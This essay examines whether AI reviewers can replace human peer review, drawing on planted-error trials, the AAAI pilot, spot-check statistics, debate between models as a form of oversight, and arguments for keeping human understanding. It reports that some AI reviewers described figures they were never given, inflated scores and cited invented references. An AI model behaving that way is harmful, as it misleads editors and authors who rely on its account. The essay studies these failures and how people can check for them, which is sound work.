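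The error rates also depend on the annotators. They started from a list of claims that FactReview's own software extracted, though they removed bad entries and added missing ones. Two annotators who labelled the same claims agreed 82.6% of the time, so some of FactReview's apparent errors and successes are matters of opinion.

Mathematical proofs allow a much more complete check. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can verify that every step follows from the ones before. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that OpenAI's model translated each argument into Lean. Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that the word appeared in none of the ten proofs. A referee who receives such a proof doesn't need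 to search it for a false step, which may be the longest part of refereeing mathematics.

OpenAI's larger release on 6 October 2026 shows that Lean helps only where someone has translated the proof. The company published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after attempting about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Lean catches a sign error if someone has translated the step that contains it. For results without a Lean version, readers must work through the argument. OpenAI wrote of an earlier batch of proofs, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

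A referee with a complete Lean proof still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem the paper claims, since a computer will also verify a proof of something slightly different. She also has to decide whether the result is new and whether it matters. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports a similar view from an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, who hold that machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding and collective checking. Outside mathematics, most papers have nothing to translate into Lean. No program can derive from the tutoring study's text, for example, that the weakest pupils were the ones who quit.

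### Checking a random sample

Experts can spot-check reviews for flaws of that kind. If they find no failures in the sample, they can quickly calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all the reviews are failures. Each randomly chosen review is sound with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ reviews in the sample are sound is $(1-p)^n$. The venue wants the largest $p$ that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time:

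$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ checks without a failure, the venue can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The AAAI pilot produced 22,977 AI reviews. The table shows how many of them someone would have to check without finding a failure to rule out various failure rates. The third column assumes each check takes 40 minutes, roughly how long scientists in the *Nature*-family study took to rate an AI review's criticisms. The last column assumes each check is a fresh five-hour review of the paper.

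| Failure rate ruled out | Clean checks needed | Hours to check for false alarms | Hours to check for missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 1,150 reviews) | 60 | 40 | 300 |
| 1% (about 230 reviews) | 300 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% (about 23 reviews) | 3,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |

In a 40-hour working week, one expert could show that fewer than one in twenty AI reviews contains false alarms that the venue counts as a failure. Doing the same for missed flaws takes 300 hours, because the expert has to review each sampled paper from scratch. A conference with thousands of reviewers could easily find 300 hours, which is only 0.3% of the roughly 115,000 hours that fresh reviews of all 22,977 papers would take.

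In the bottom row, the venue needs about 15,000 hours, or eight people working full time for a year, to show that fewer than one review in a thousand misses a grave flaw. This is 13% of the time needed to review everything again, however long each review takes, because 3,000 checks are 13% of 22,977. (The exact number of checks is nearer 2,800, because the sample is a sizeable part of the whole.) So a venue can verify the average quality of AI reviews with little work, but it needs much more to rule out rare, grave failures.

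How much this matters depends on the venue. If a machine learning conference accepts 23 bad papers because the AI reviews missed something, the harm is probably small compared with the harm from its ordinary mistakes. A medical journal might not tolerate even one review that misses a dangerous error in a drug trial. The journal could concentrate its checks on the papers where a failure would do the most harm, but each group of papers needs its own sample. To be 95% sure that none of 1,000 drug-trial reviews is a failure, the journal would have to check 950 of them.

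These sums also assume that the expert always recognizes a failure. Suppose she notices only a fraction $s$ of the serious flaws that the AI missed. A clean sample then limits $p \times s$ to $3/n$, so the real bound is

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{ns}.$$

If the expert notices only half of the failures, 60 clean checks rule out only a 10% failure rate, and ruling out 5% takes 120 checks and 600 hours. If experts noticed failures as rarely as the 79 human reviewers, only one of whom noticed the planted error, 60 clean checks would not rule out any failure rate. A venue can estimate $s$, the share of failures that experts notice, by planting errors in some of the papers it gives them. This adds work to the spot check but lets the venue judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

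Unless the venue defines failure narrowly, a spot check of 60 reviews would probably turn up several failures. The best AI reviewers missed between a fifth and a third of the planted errors, and real papers contain flaws that are harder to see. The venue would then have to decide what failure rate it can accept. It could reasonably compare that rate with the rate for human reviews, though measuring the human rate would take as much work again.

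### AI critics with a human judge

An editor learns little about any one review from a random sample. A venue can examine every review without paying experts to do it by having a second model criticize the first one's work and asking a person to rule only on the objections. This could especially help catch flaws the first model missed. Suppose the second model flagged to the editor of the tutoring paper that the tutored group's average leaves out the pupils who quit, and cited the table that shows it. She might never have found that flaw herself, but she could confirm it in five minutes.

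The AAAI pilot is the largest trial of this kind. GPT-5 wrote its 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, using credits that OpenAI donated. It examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A smaller model, o4-mini, then checked the finished reviews for problems, and Biswas and colleagues inspected every review it flagged. They found several papers that revealed their authors' identities and a few that raised ethical concerns, such as possible breaches of a software licence.

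The pilot shows that people can oversee tens of thousands of AI reviews if a model picks out the ones to look at. But the critic only checked for offensive language, bias, missing sections and breaches of anonymity. It had no access to the papers, so it could not tell whether a criticism was false or a review had missed a flaw.

The organizers did check for one kind of factual error, invented references. They drew 100 reviews at random and ran the 1,356 citations in them through a commercial detection tool. The tool accepted 1,346, and the organizers looked up the other ten by hand. All ten works existed, though one citation named the wrong venue. If the tool overlooked no inventions, the rule of three puts the share of reviews with an invented reference below 3%. The check took little human work because the tool left only ten citations to examine.

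The organizers relied on a survey to assess overall quality, with 2,009 of its 5,834 responses about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, though they thought AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Just over half (53.9%) found the AI reviews useful, and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

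A survey is an easy way to learn whether people like AI reviews, but it is weak evidence that the reviews are right. Nobody had an independent list of the papers' flaws to check the reviews against, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. Many respondents also complained that the AI reviews were too long. Padding alone raises a review's scores, so length may partly explain why respondents preferred the AI reviews on thoroughness.

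Yue and colleagues tested more directly how well people can judge a model's objections. Ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper, one unaided, one with a report from Codex and one with a report from FactReview. The researchers compared the problems each review raised with their annotated list.

| Condition | Known problems reported per paper | Minutes per review |
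|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| With a Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| With a FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 |

With FactReview, the students reported two-thirds more problems in about a quarter of the time. That is more than the tenth of $R$ that would count as a cheap check, but in that time the students produced a usable review as well as checking the AI's findings. In a separate exercise, they looked at the evidence for findings that the unaided reviewers had not made and accepted 84.6% of FactReview's and 72.9% of Codex's, so they didn't simply approve whatever they read.

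The result is less impressive as a search for missed flaws. Yue and colleagues drew the 36 papers from a set of 60, and by their published totals, those 60 had at least 23 known problems each on average. If the 36 were typical, the students with FactReview reported at most about 40% of the known problems, although the system had flagged about three-quarters of them. The students may have thought the other flagged problems trivial, or may not have worked through the whole report. In 25 minutes they can hardly have searched the paper for problems the report had left out, and FactReview had missed 23% of the confirmed problems that unaided reviewers found. The list of known problems also started from FactReview's own list of claims, which probably raised its score.

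Researchers in AI safety have proposed debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. One model could defend a review while the other attacked it, and each could answer the other's points. Ideally, the argument would narrow to something the editor can settle herself, such as whether a particular table includes the pupils who quit. Goldman's novice also learns from watching experts answer each other. Human experts rarely have time to argue over every paper, but models can. A rebuttal might also help the editor discard false objections. The students in Yue and colleagues' study saw no rebuttals, so their results support critique rather than debate. Goldman's concern about debate also applies here, since an editor who can't assess the disputed point may side with the model that argues more smoothly.

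Neither a critic nor a debate helps with a flaw that no model raises. How often that happens depends on whether different models miss the same flaws, which Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics data partly show. For numerical and citation errors, whether Skepthical found an error barely predicted whether Claude Code would. Given their separate detection rates, both systems would miss about 2% of the numerical errors and 39% of the citation errors. Flaws may be more likely to escape both systems on the papers where help is most needed, because the AI reviewers tended to do badly on the same papers.

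## The case that a more reliable AI reviewer makes human review redundant

Having people check an AI reviewer makes sense as long as people are the better judges. But suppose the AI is right more often than any referee the editor could find. If a referee disagrees with it, the referee is probably wrong, and an editor who sides with the referee will usually make a worse decision. Human review would then be redundant, and it wouldn't matter how cheaply people can check the AI.

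This argument needs evidence that AI reviewers are more reliable. It also needs a reason why the weaker judge should have no say, since a second opinion often helps even when it comes from someone less expert.

### A contest with well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that commissions reviews of academics' drafts before the authors send them to a journal. Experts in the field choose reviewers from other institutions. The service pays the reviewers well, asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions, and tells them that good reviews will probably lead to more work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

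An AI that beats these reviewers should also beat the unpaid volunteers on whom journals rely. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) recounts an argument by the psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, that the volunteers are the fairer comparison because the median reviewer is the alternative an editor actually has. King and Worthington chose the harder test, and King told Times Higher Education (*AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*) that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

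They used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which came to 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions:

- In the matched condition, it received the anonymized manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, and had no tools.
- In the tuned condition, it received the same manuscript with instructions written for an AI, and could search the web. It made 12.4 searches per review on average.

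King and Worthington wrote the tuned instructions before any judging began and left the judging criteria out of them. The human reviewers had the advantage of being able to open supplementary files, which Claude could not do. Claude may also have had an advantage, because its training data could include work that appeared after the authors submitted their drafts.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company, so Claude's reviews were not judged by a related model. It first identified from each paper the topics a review should cover, then compared the two reviews on those topics. Three former editors of major journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs. According to Turner, they did not know that an AI had written one review in each pair.

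GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. The editors preferred it in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). The AI reviews were also rated higher on average in all seven areas that Times Higher Education lists, including methods, theory and treatment of sources.

The editors' figure is less certain than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs, which by the rule of three means it would prefer the human review in fewer than about 2% of similar pairs. The editors favoured the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, but they covered only ten pairs, so the uncertainty is greater.

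An AI judge might favor AI reviews just for their style. To test this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead in both tests. The length comparison matters because padding alone raises the marks experts give a review. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews.

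### What the judges had to go on

The political scientist Paul Musgrave objects that the judges did not have the papers, and concludes in *The Machine Starts* that the experiment tested whether people and models prefer the form of an AI review, not its scholarship. That conclusion goes a little too far. The overall ranking did rest on the reviews alone, as King and Worthington explain, but a judge comparing two reviews can see that only one raises a serious problem. Without the paper, he can't tell whether the problem is real or whether both reviews missed a worse one. The separate check against the manuscripts covers false claims, but not missed flaws. Musgrave also complains that no test separated form from substance, but rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style was such a test.

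His complaint about the marking scheme is harder to answer. A scheme with seven areas rewards a review that comments on all seven, but a good referee may spend most of a report on the one problem that matters. A review of the tutoring study that commented on every area could easily outscore one that said little except that the weakest pupils had dropped out of the average.

In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, the sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026) gathers several further objections from other scholars. He reports that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a range that includes purely qualitative work. A language model drew up the areas of comparison, and experts only checked them. The former editors may also have worked outside the fields of the papers they judged. If so, they were in much the same position as Goldman's novice, and their preference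 shows which review seemed better to experienced readers who could not verify either one.

The low rate of incorrect claims also conflicts with the study of *Nature*-family papers, in which all three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than those models, which may explain the difference. The two studies may also have counted different kinds of mistakes. A reviewer can describe a manuscript accurately and still criticize it for something specialists would defend, and comparing the review with the manuscript won't reveal that mistake.

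King and Worthington state that they did not measure how much the authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen to science if everyone switched to AI reviews. The experiment also did not include a correct verdict for each paper. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper suits a journal or meets a particular standard, so the reviewers were trying to help authors rather than decide whether papers should be accepted. The results are good evidence that Claude writes reviews that informed readers prefer, and probably more accurate ones, but only indirect evidence that an editor who followed Claude would accept the right papers.

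### Comparisons at medical journals

King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, with conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and more varied points of substance than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors of a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews came from an AI. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

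These findings can both be true. The *BMJ Open* comparison looked at what reviews contained, while the cardiology editors rated the quality of reviews. A review can score well for clarity and helpfulness while covering less. The studies also used different models and papers.

In a third comparison, *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report preliminary results for 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions to the *BMJ*. One experienced editor rated them all on an eight-question form with a five-point scale. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.70 for the human reviews, and 4.00 for constructiveness, against 3.00. The widest gap, 3.72 against 1.80, was for comments on the writing, organization, tables and figures, which is probably where an editor least needs a specialist.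 The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now old. Ratings of five papers by one editor are limited evidence, but Alahdab and colleagues plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals.

### How many planted errors referees find

Ratings of reviews depend on the rater. Trials with planted errors avoid this problem, and medical journals have run them on human referees for almost thirty years.

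In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number they found.

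In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Training reviewers to find errors had only a small effect.

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same three papers to 15 language models. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and that even the weakest model found more than half, while the human reviewers had found about 27%. (This is slightly lower than the human figure for major errors, presumably because it includes the minor ones.) The 2008 papers may have been in the models'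 training data, so the team also planted the same 14 types of error in 58 clinical trials published in 2026. Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of those. The models took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per review on average.

The gap is enormous, but the comparison was not quite fair. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had found a reason to reject the paper. Geekweek reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, made this point to *Science*, noting that a language model won't stop looking. The marking may also be a weakness. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that the models Fable 5 and Opus 5 marked the reviews against a fixed answer key, with the reviewers' identities hidden. Anthropic makes both models and the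 top scorer, though a fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than an open-ended rating would. The detection rate also has to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that objected to everything would find every error.

AI may be unusually good at reviewing clinical trials, because they follow strict conventions about randomization, blinding and the reporting of outcomes, and a model trained on those conventions can use them to locate errors. GPT-5.5 found between 61% and 81% of the planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Some AI reviewers do far worse. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that its AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had provided. It recommends them only as a complement to human reviewers. So the evidence supports a claim only about the best current systems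 on certain kinds of error.

A referee can also reach the right verdict without finding most of the errors, because one fatal mistake is enough to justify rejection. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed that the randomization was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Human referees may therefore be considerably better at verdicts than a 27% detection rate suggests. An AI that catches nearly every error could be better still, but these trials didn't measure how much better.

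### Weighing one strong judge against several weaker ones

Suppose the AI reviewer does reach the right verdict more often than human reviewers do. Whether the humans are then redundant depends on how large the difference is and how many humans there are.

Take a paper that is either sound or seriously flawed, with even odds. A judge who is right with probability $p$ passes it. If the judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed papers, the odds that the paper is sound rise from 1 to $p/(1-p)$. A rejection divides the odds by the same amount. As in Goldman's calculation, these factors multiply when the judges' errors are independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

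$$\ln\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} = \sum_i v_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $v_i$ is $+1$ if judge $i$ passes the paper and $-1$ if he rejects it. The editor should accept the paper when the sum is positive. In effect each judge has a vote with weight $\ln(p_i/(1-p_i))$. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that no other way of combining the verdicts is right more often.

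In a hypothetical example, an AI reviewer that is right 95% of the time has a weight of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, and a human referee who is right 80% of the time has a weight of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Two such referees have a combined weight of 2.77, which is less than the AI's, so they cannot change the verdict even when they agree. Three have a combined weight of 4.16 and can overturn it, but only if they are unanimous.

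| Referees who all disagree with the AI | Their combined weight | Chance that the AI is right anyway | Accuracy the AI needs to outweigh them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 83% | 80% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 54% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 4.16 | 23% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 5.55 | 7% | 99.6% |

The last column shows that an AI reviewer can be better than every individual referee and still not make a panel of them redundant. An AI reviewer that is right 90% of the time is better than any of these referees, but if two of them both disagree with it, they should overrule it. To make a panel of three redundant, it has to be right more than 98.5% of the time.

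An editor might still decide that three referees are not worth the time they take, even if their reviews aren't strictly redundant. All three are right and the AI is wrong on 2.6% of papers ($0.05 \times 0.8^3$). They are all wrong and the AI is right on 0.8% ($0.95 \times 0.2^3$). Overruling the AI only when all three disagree with it therefore raises the share of correct verdicts from 95% to 96.8%. If each review takes five hours, that is 15 hours per paper, or over 800 hours for each extra correct verdict. The editor can save more than half of that time by asking the referees one at a time and stopping as soon as one agrees with the AI, because they can then no longer be unanimous against it.

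### When the humans could still change the verdict

The example of the two powerless referees depends on a series of assumptions, and several of them fail in ordinary peer review.

This calculation assumes that half the papers are sound. At a selective venue, a much smaller share deserves to get in. If one in four does, the log-odds sum starts at $\ln(1/3) \approx -1.10$ instead of 0. The odds that a paper is sound are then about 6 to 1 after the AI accepts it, and two human rejections lower the probability to 28%. So the two referees can overturn the AI when it accepts a paper, but not when it rejects one.

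The argument also assumes that accepting a flawed paper is as bad as rejecting a sound one. Suppose a medical journal thinks that publishing a flawed drug trial is nine times as harmful as turning away a sound one, so it accepts a paper only if it is at least 90% sure the paper is sound. If the paper was as likely to be sound as flawed before review, a pass from the AI makes the journal 95% sure. An objection from one referee who is much less accurate than the AI lowers that to 83%, so the journal should reject the paper.

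Another assumption is that the AI is equally accurate on every paper. An AI reviewer that is right 99% of the time on 90% of papers, but only 60% of the time on the other 10%, is still right about 95% of the time overall. On that 10%, its weight is 0.41, less than one ordinary referee's. The editor can use this lower weight only if she can tell which papers it applies to. Unusual methods or a very new field might be a clue.

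The calculation also assumes that the editor knows how accurate each judge is and that the judges err independently. Referees trained in the same methods may all overlook the same fault, in which case the combined weight of three referees is less than 4.16. Finally, the calculation assumes that each paper has a correct verdict.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the editor may have choices besides accepting and rejecting. When both referees disagree with the AI, its verdict is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but the probability that it is right is only 54%, down from the 95% she would have assumed without their reviews. An editor who learned this would want to ask somebody else or send the authors a question.

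The formula also counts only a referee's verdict and ignores his reasons. If a referee points out the problem with the pupils who quit the tutoring, the editor can check the table that shows it. Once she has, it hardly matters that he is usually right only 80% of the time. An objection she can verify deserves whatever weight the evidence gives it, which may be far more than 1.39. Ignoring reasons is the biggest gap in the formal argument, though taking them into account would also help the AI, which gives reasons too.

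### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers have asked the same question about a person who can defer to someone with better judgment. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that when we have good grounds to think someone is more likely than we are to reach the truth on some subject, the fact that she believes something about it should replace our own reasons rather than be added to them. Zagzebski calls this preemption and adapted it from Joseph Raz's account of political authority.

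The main argument for this view is about track records. Suppose an editor agrees that the AI reviewer judges papers better than she does, but overrules it whenever her own reading strongly suggests a different verdict. If her strong impressions are no more reliable than her ordinary judgment, she will be wrong on most of the papers where she overrules the AI, and would do better to always accept its verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts, the weighting rule leads to the same policy whenever the AI's weight is greater than hers, because the weighted sum then always matches the AI's verdict.

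The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), that someone who gives up her own reasons has no way to notice that an authority has gone badly wrong. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence to weigh alongside our other evidence. For example, if an AI peer reviewer describes a figure that nobody gave it, as the AI reviewers did in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, an editor who has set aside everything she knows about the paper has no grounds for doubting the description.

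A defender of preemption can reply that the editor sets aside her reasons about the paper's merits but keeps her reasons about whether the reviewer is competent. If the AI describes a figure it never received, that is evidence of incompetence, so she may stop deferring. This is a fair reply, but someone can notice the problem only by comparing the review with the material the AI received. If everyone at a venue deferred completely, nobody would make that comparison, and the venue would learn of such failures late or never. The reply therefore works only if some people keep reading papers, perhaps for a random sample of the reviews, while deferring on the rest.

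### Experts who overrule a better formula

Psychologists have long studied what happens when experts can overrule a more accurate method. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl surveyed nearly 100 studies comparing experts' judgments with the results of a statistical formula. The formula matched or outperformed the experts in almost every study, even though it was often very simple.

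In one of these studies, by Leli and Filskov, clinicians and a formula used the same test results to identify patients with progressive brain damage. The formula was right in 83% of new cases and the experienced clinicians in 58%. Seeing the formula's answers raised the clinicians' accuracy to 75%, but it would have been eight percentage points higher if they had copied those answers instead of also using their own judgment.

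The same could happen in an editor's office. If she gives the AI and two referees one vote each and follows the majority, the share of correct verdicts in the earlier example falls from 95% to 94.4%. Consulting the referees is then worse than redundant, because it takes ten hours per paper and makes the verdicts slightly less accurate. This is probably the most practical form of the argument, since few editors use logarithmic weights for their referees.

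Dawes, Faust and Meehl allowed experts to overrule a formula in one kind of case. Meehl had imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is rare, easy to see, almost decisive, and absent from the information the formula used. A referee would have a comparable reason for overruling an AI if he knew that the owners of a data set had withdrawn it last week because it was corrupt, but not if he just had a general feeling that the paper was unconvincing. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are allowed to make exceptions tend to find far too many.

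This research may not carry over to AI reviewers, for two reasons. First, researchers built and tested the formulas on cases whose outcomes they later learned, such as whether a patient had brain damage. No one has tested an AI reviewer's verdicts that way on thousands of ordinary papers. Second, the clinicians mostly contributed a judgment, whereas a referee can contribute an observation that someone else can confirm. The pupils who quit the tutoring programme are not a broken leg in Meehl's sense, because the AI had the table and missed what it showed. The editor should still overrule the AI once she has seen the table for herself.

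### What would become redundant

The argument shows that human verdicts can become redundant when the AI's weight exceeds the combined weight of all available referees, their errors are independent, the venue has only two options, and the referees offer nothing the editor can check. No study has yet shown that a real venue meets these conditions, but the planted-error results make it plausible that AI reviewers already outweigh a single referee in judging whether a clinical trial contains a standard methodological error.

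King and Worthington's own proposals would keep people involved. According to Times Higher Education, the one they consider most realistic is for some journals to stop routinely using human reviews. Authors would submit their paper with an AI review, produced using the journal's official instructions, and their reply to it. The editor could order a second AI review with private instructions, and would call in a human reviewer only if she thought it necessary. King imagines the process could take a week and a half. In terms of the weighting rule, this uses human time only where the AI's verdict is in doubt, which is sensible if the editor can recognize those papers.

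Turner had earlier argued that AI should do quality control while people judge novelty and feasibility. He now thinks this division may have been too cautious about how much AI can help authors. But he points out that King and Worthington's results don't address the other job of review, helping editors decide what to publish. He thinks a person who is accountable for the decision should judge whether a sound paper is important enough for a particular journal, so a higher rate of correct verdicts from AI doesn't answer his objection.

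## The case for keeping human judgment even if AI judges better

The argument that human review is redundant is based on AI reaching the right verdict more often than people do. Someone can accept that it does and still want people to review papers, if reviewing has a purpose besides reaching the right verdict. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) defend a view of this kind in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI does the main work of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do, so evidence that AI reviews better would not count against their view.

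They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. They think people should use the vaccines it describes. But nobody would know why the vaccines worked or how to carry on if the oracle disappeared, and somebody would still have to decide what to ask it.

### What science is for

Heidari and Mohseni hold that science has an aim it cannot do without, which they call "durable, collective human understanding of the world". People pursue this understanding to serve their own ends and values. Each part of this principle has a definite meaning:

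- Understanding goes beyond knowledge. A student can know that a theorem is true because her professor told her, but she understands it only once she grasps why. A community that understands a result can explain it, challenge it, and go on doing both without depending on a particular AI system.
- Collective understanding does not require any one person to grasp everything. Scientists can divide it among themselves, as long as together they can check and contest their field's claims.
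- Durable understanding lasts because each generation of researchers passes it on to the next. An archive of results is not enough.
- Human ends and values determine which questions are worth pursuing and what the answers mean for people.

They give three rationales for the principle. The intrinsic rationale is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The instrumental rationale is that people who understand how something works, including an AI system, can foresee, diagnose and correct its failures. An AI with an excellent record may still go wrong in a new field or pursue aims its users don't share, and users can't confirm that it hasn't by relying on AI alone. The last rationale is collective self-determination. People must understand something before they can contest it, and a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue.

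### When a task can go to AI

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test from the principle. The first part, on understanding, allows researchers to hand a task to AI only if their community could still explain, defend and challenge the resulting claims without the AI's help, and will keep the skills to do so. The second, on direction, requires accountable people to keep deciding which questions matter and what findings mean.

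How much AI may do then depends on the task. Researchers can hand over most of the work of confirming that their results reproduce, because that work doesn't produce new understanding. They should keep the final judgment on what the results mean, because someone who simply accepts an AI's interpretation doesn't understand the results herself.

In peer review, AI may openly check statistics, code, references and whether the paper meets the venue's requirements. A human reviewer, whose name the editor knows, should understand and evaluate the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. Heidari and Mohseni see this referee partly as a test reader. If she can't follow the argument, the authors need to know, even if an AI could follow it easily. An AI might predict better than any single referee where readers will struggle to follow a paper, but if it replaced the referee,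 a paper could enter the scientific record before anyone except its authors had understood it.

This referee does less than a full review. If she needs an hour or two to grasp the tutoring paper's argument, and a full review takes five hours, the venue saves more than half of the work. Her time is still well above the tenth of $R$ that would count as cheap.

If AI is the better judge and is limited to mechanical checks, the editor might never hear about the paper's worst flaw. Noticing that the tutored group's average leaves out the pupils who quit is not a mechanical check. The two-part test doesn't seem to require that limit, because once an AI has pointed to the table, the referee can understand the objection and defend or reject it herself. Heidari and Mohseni describe their recommendations as defaults that a field can adapt by applying the test, so a venue could accept their principle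 and still commission a full AI review, provided it stopped the AI from doing the referee's thinking for her. Jacobson (2025), in *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed*, proposes a trial in which referees see the AI review only after they complete their own.

### Correct results that nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified if someone has checked it by a method the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. They call a verified finding understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Some of the Lean-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 may be verified but not understood, because a computer can confirm every step even when no mathematician knows why the theorem holds.

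They would let people use verified findings straight away, under four rules:

- Authors who report a result found by AI state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Authors whose argument relies on a result that nobody understands say so.
- Funders pay for the work of understanding verified results, and institutions give researchers credit for it.
- Researchers start with the findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what people should pursue.

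A referee is unlikely to understand why a result holds if its authors can't explain it. She can still judge whether they are open about this and whether the result matters enough to publish.

Insisting on human understanding could lead to deaths if AI working alone would find a cure years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their principle governs what the scientific record presents as understood, and does not restrict which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. A drug that AI discovered could likewise reach patients once it had worked in clinical trials, while researchers tried to find out why it worked. They add that a society that uses what it doesn't understand is less able to foresee and correct any harm that results.

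This reply covers cases where people use a result early, but in other cases the research itself would go faster without human involvement. For those cases, Heidari and Mohseni propose an urgent-need track, on which researchers may leave even the investigation and interpretation entirely to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree to it democratically, the researchers must disclose it, and the results must get priority for later explanation. People would still decide which questions to pursue.

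They concede that a drawback remains, because researchers who are explaining results that already work aren't looking for new ones. Jacobson estimates that peer review takes referees 12 million hours a year, assuming 30,000 journals that each publish 50 papers, two referees per paper and four hours per review. That is full-time work for about 6,400 people, and Jacobson thinks that reviews of rejected papers could multiply it by five or more. The delay to patients is probably a smaller problem, because authors can post a preprint while the referees are reading. If one referee per paper spent two hours on the central argument, keeping human understanding in peer review would take a quarter of the time that Jacobson estimates peer review takes now.

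### Who answers for the verdict

Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* that a peer detects errors, but also takes part in the same disputes as the author and can see what the author is trying to achieve. He writes that a language model has no stake in whether a finding is true and cannot "be embarrassed to be wrong". Authors can question a human referee and try to change the referee's mind. If an AI's output affects the decision on a paper, it is unclear whether the editor, the publisher or the model's supplier should answer for it, and each can disclaim responsibility.

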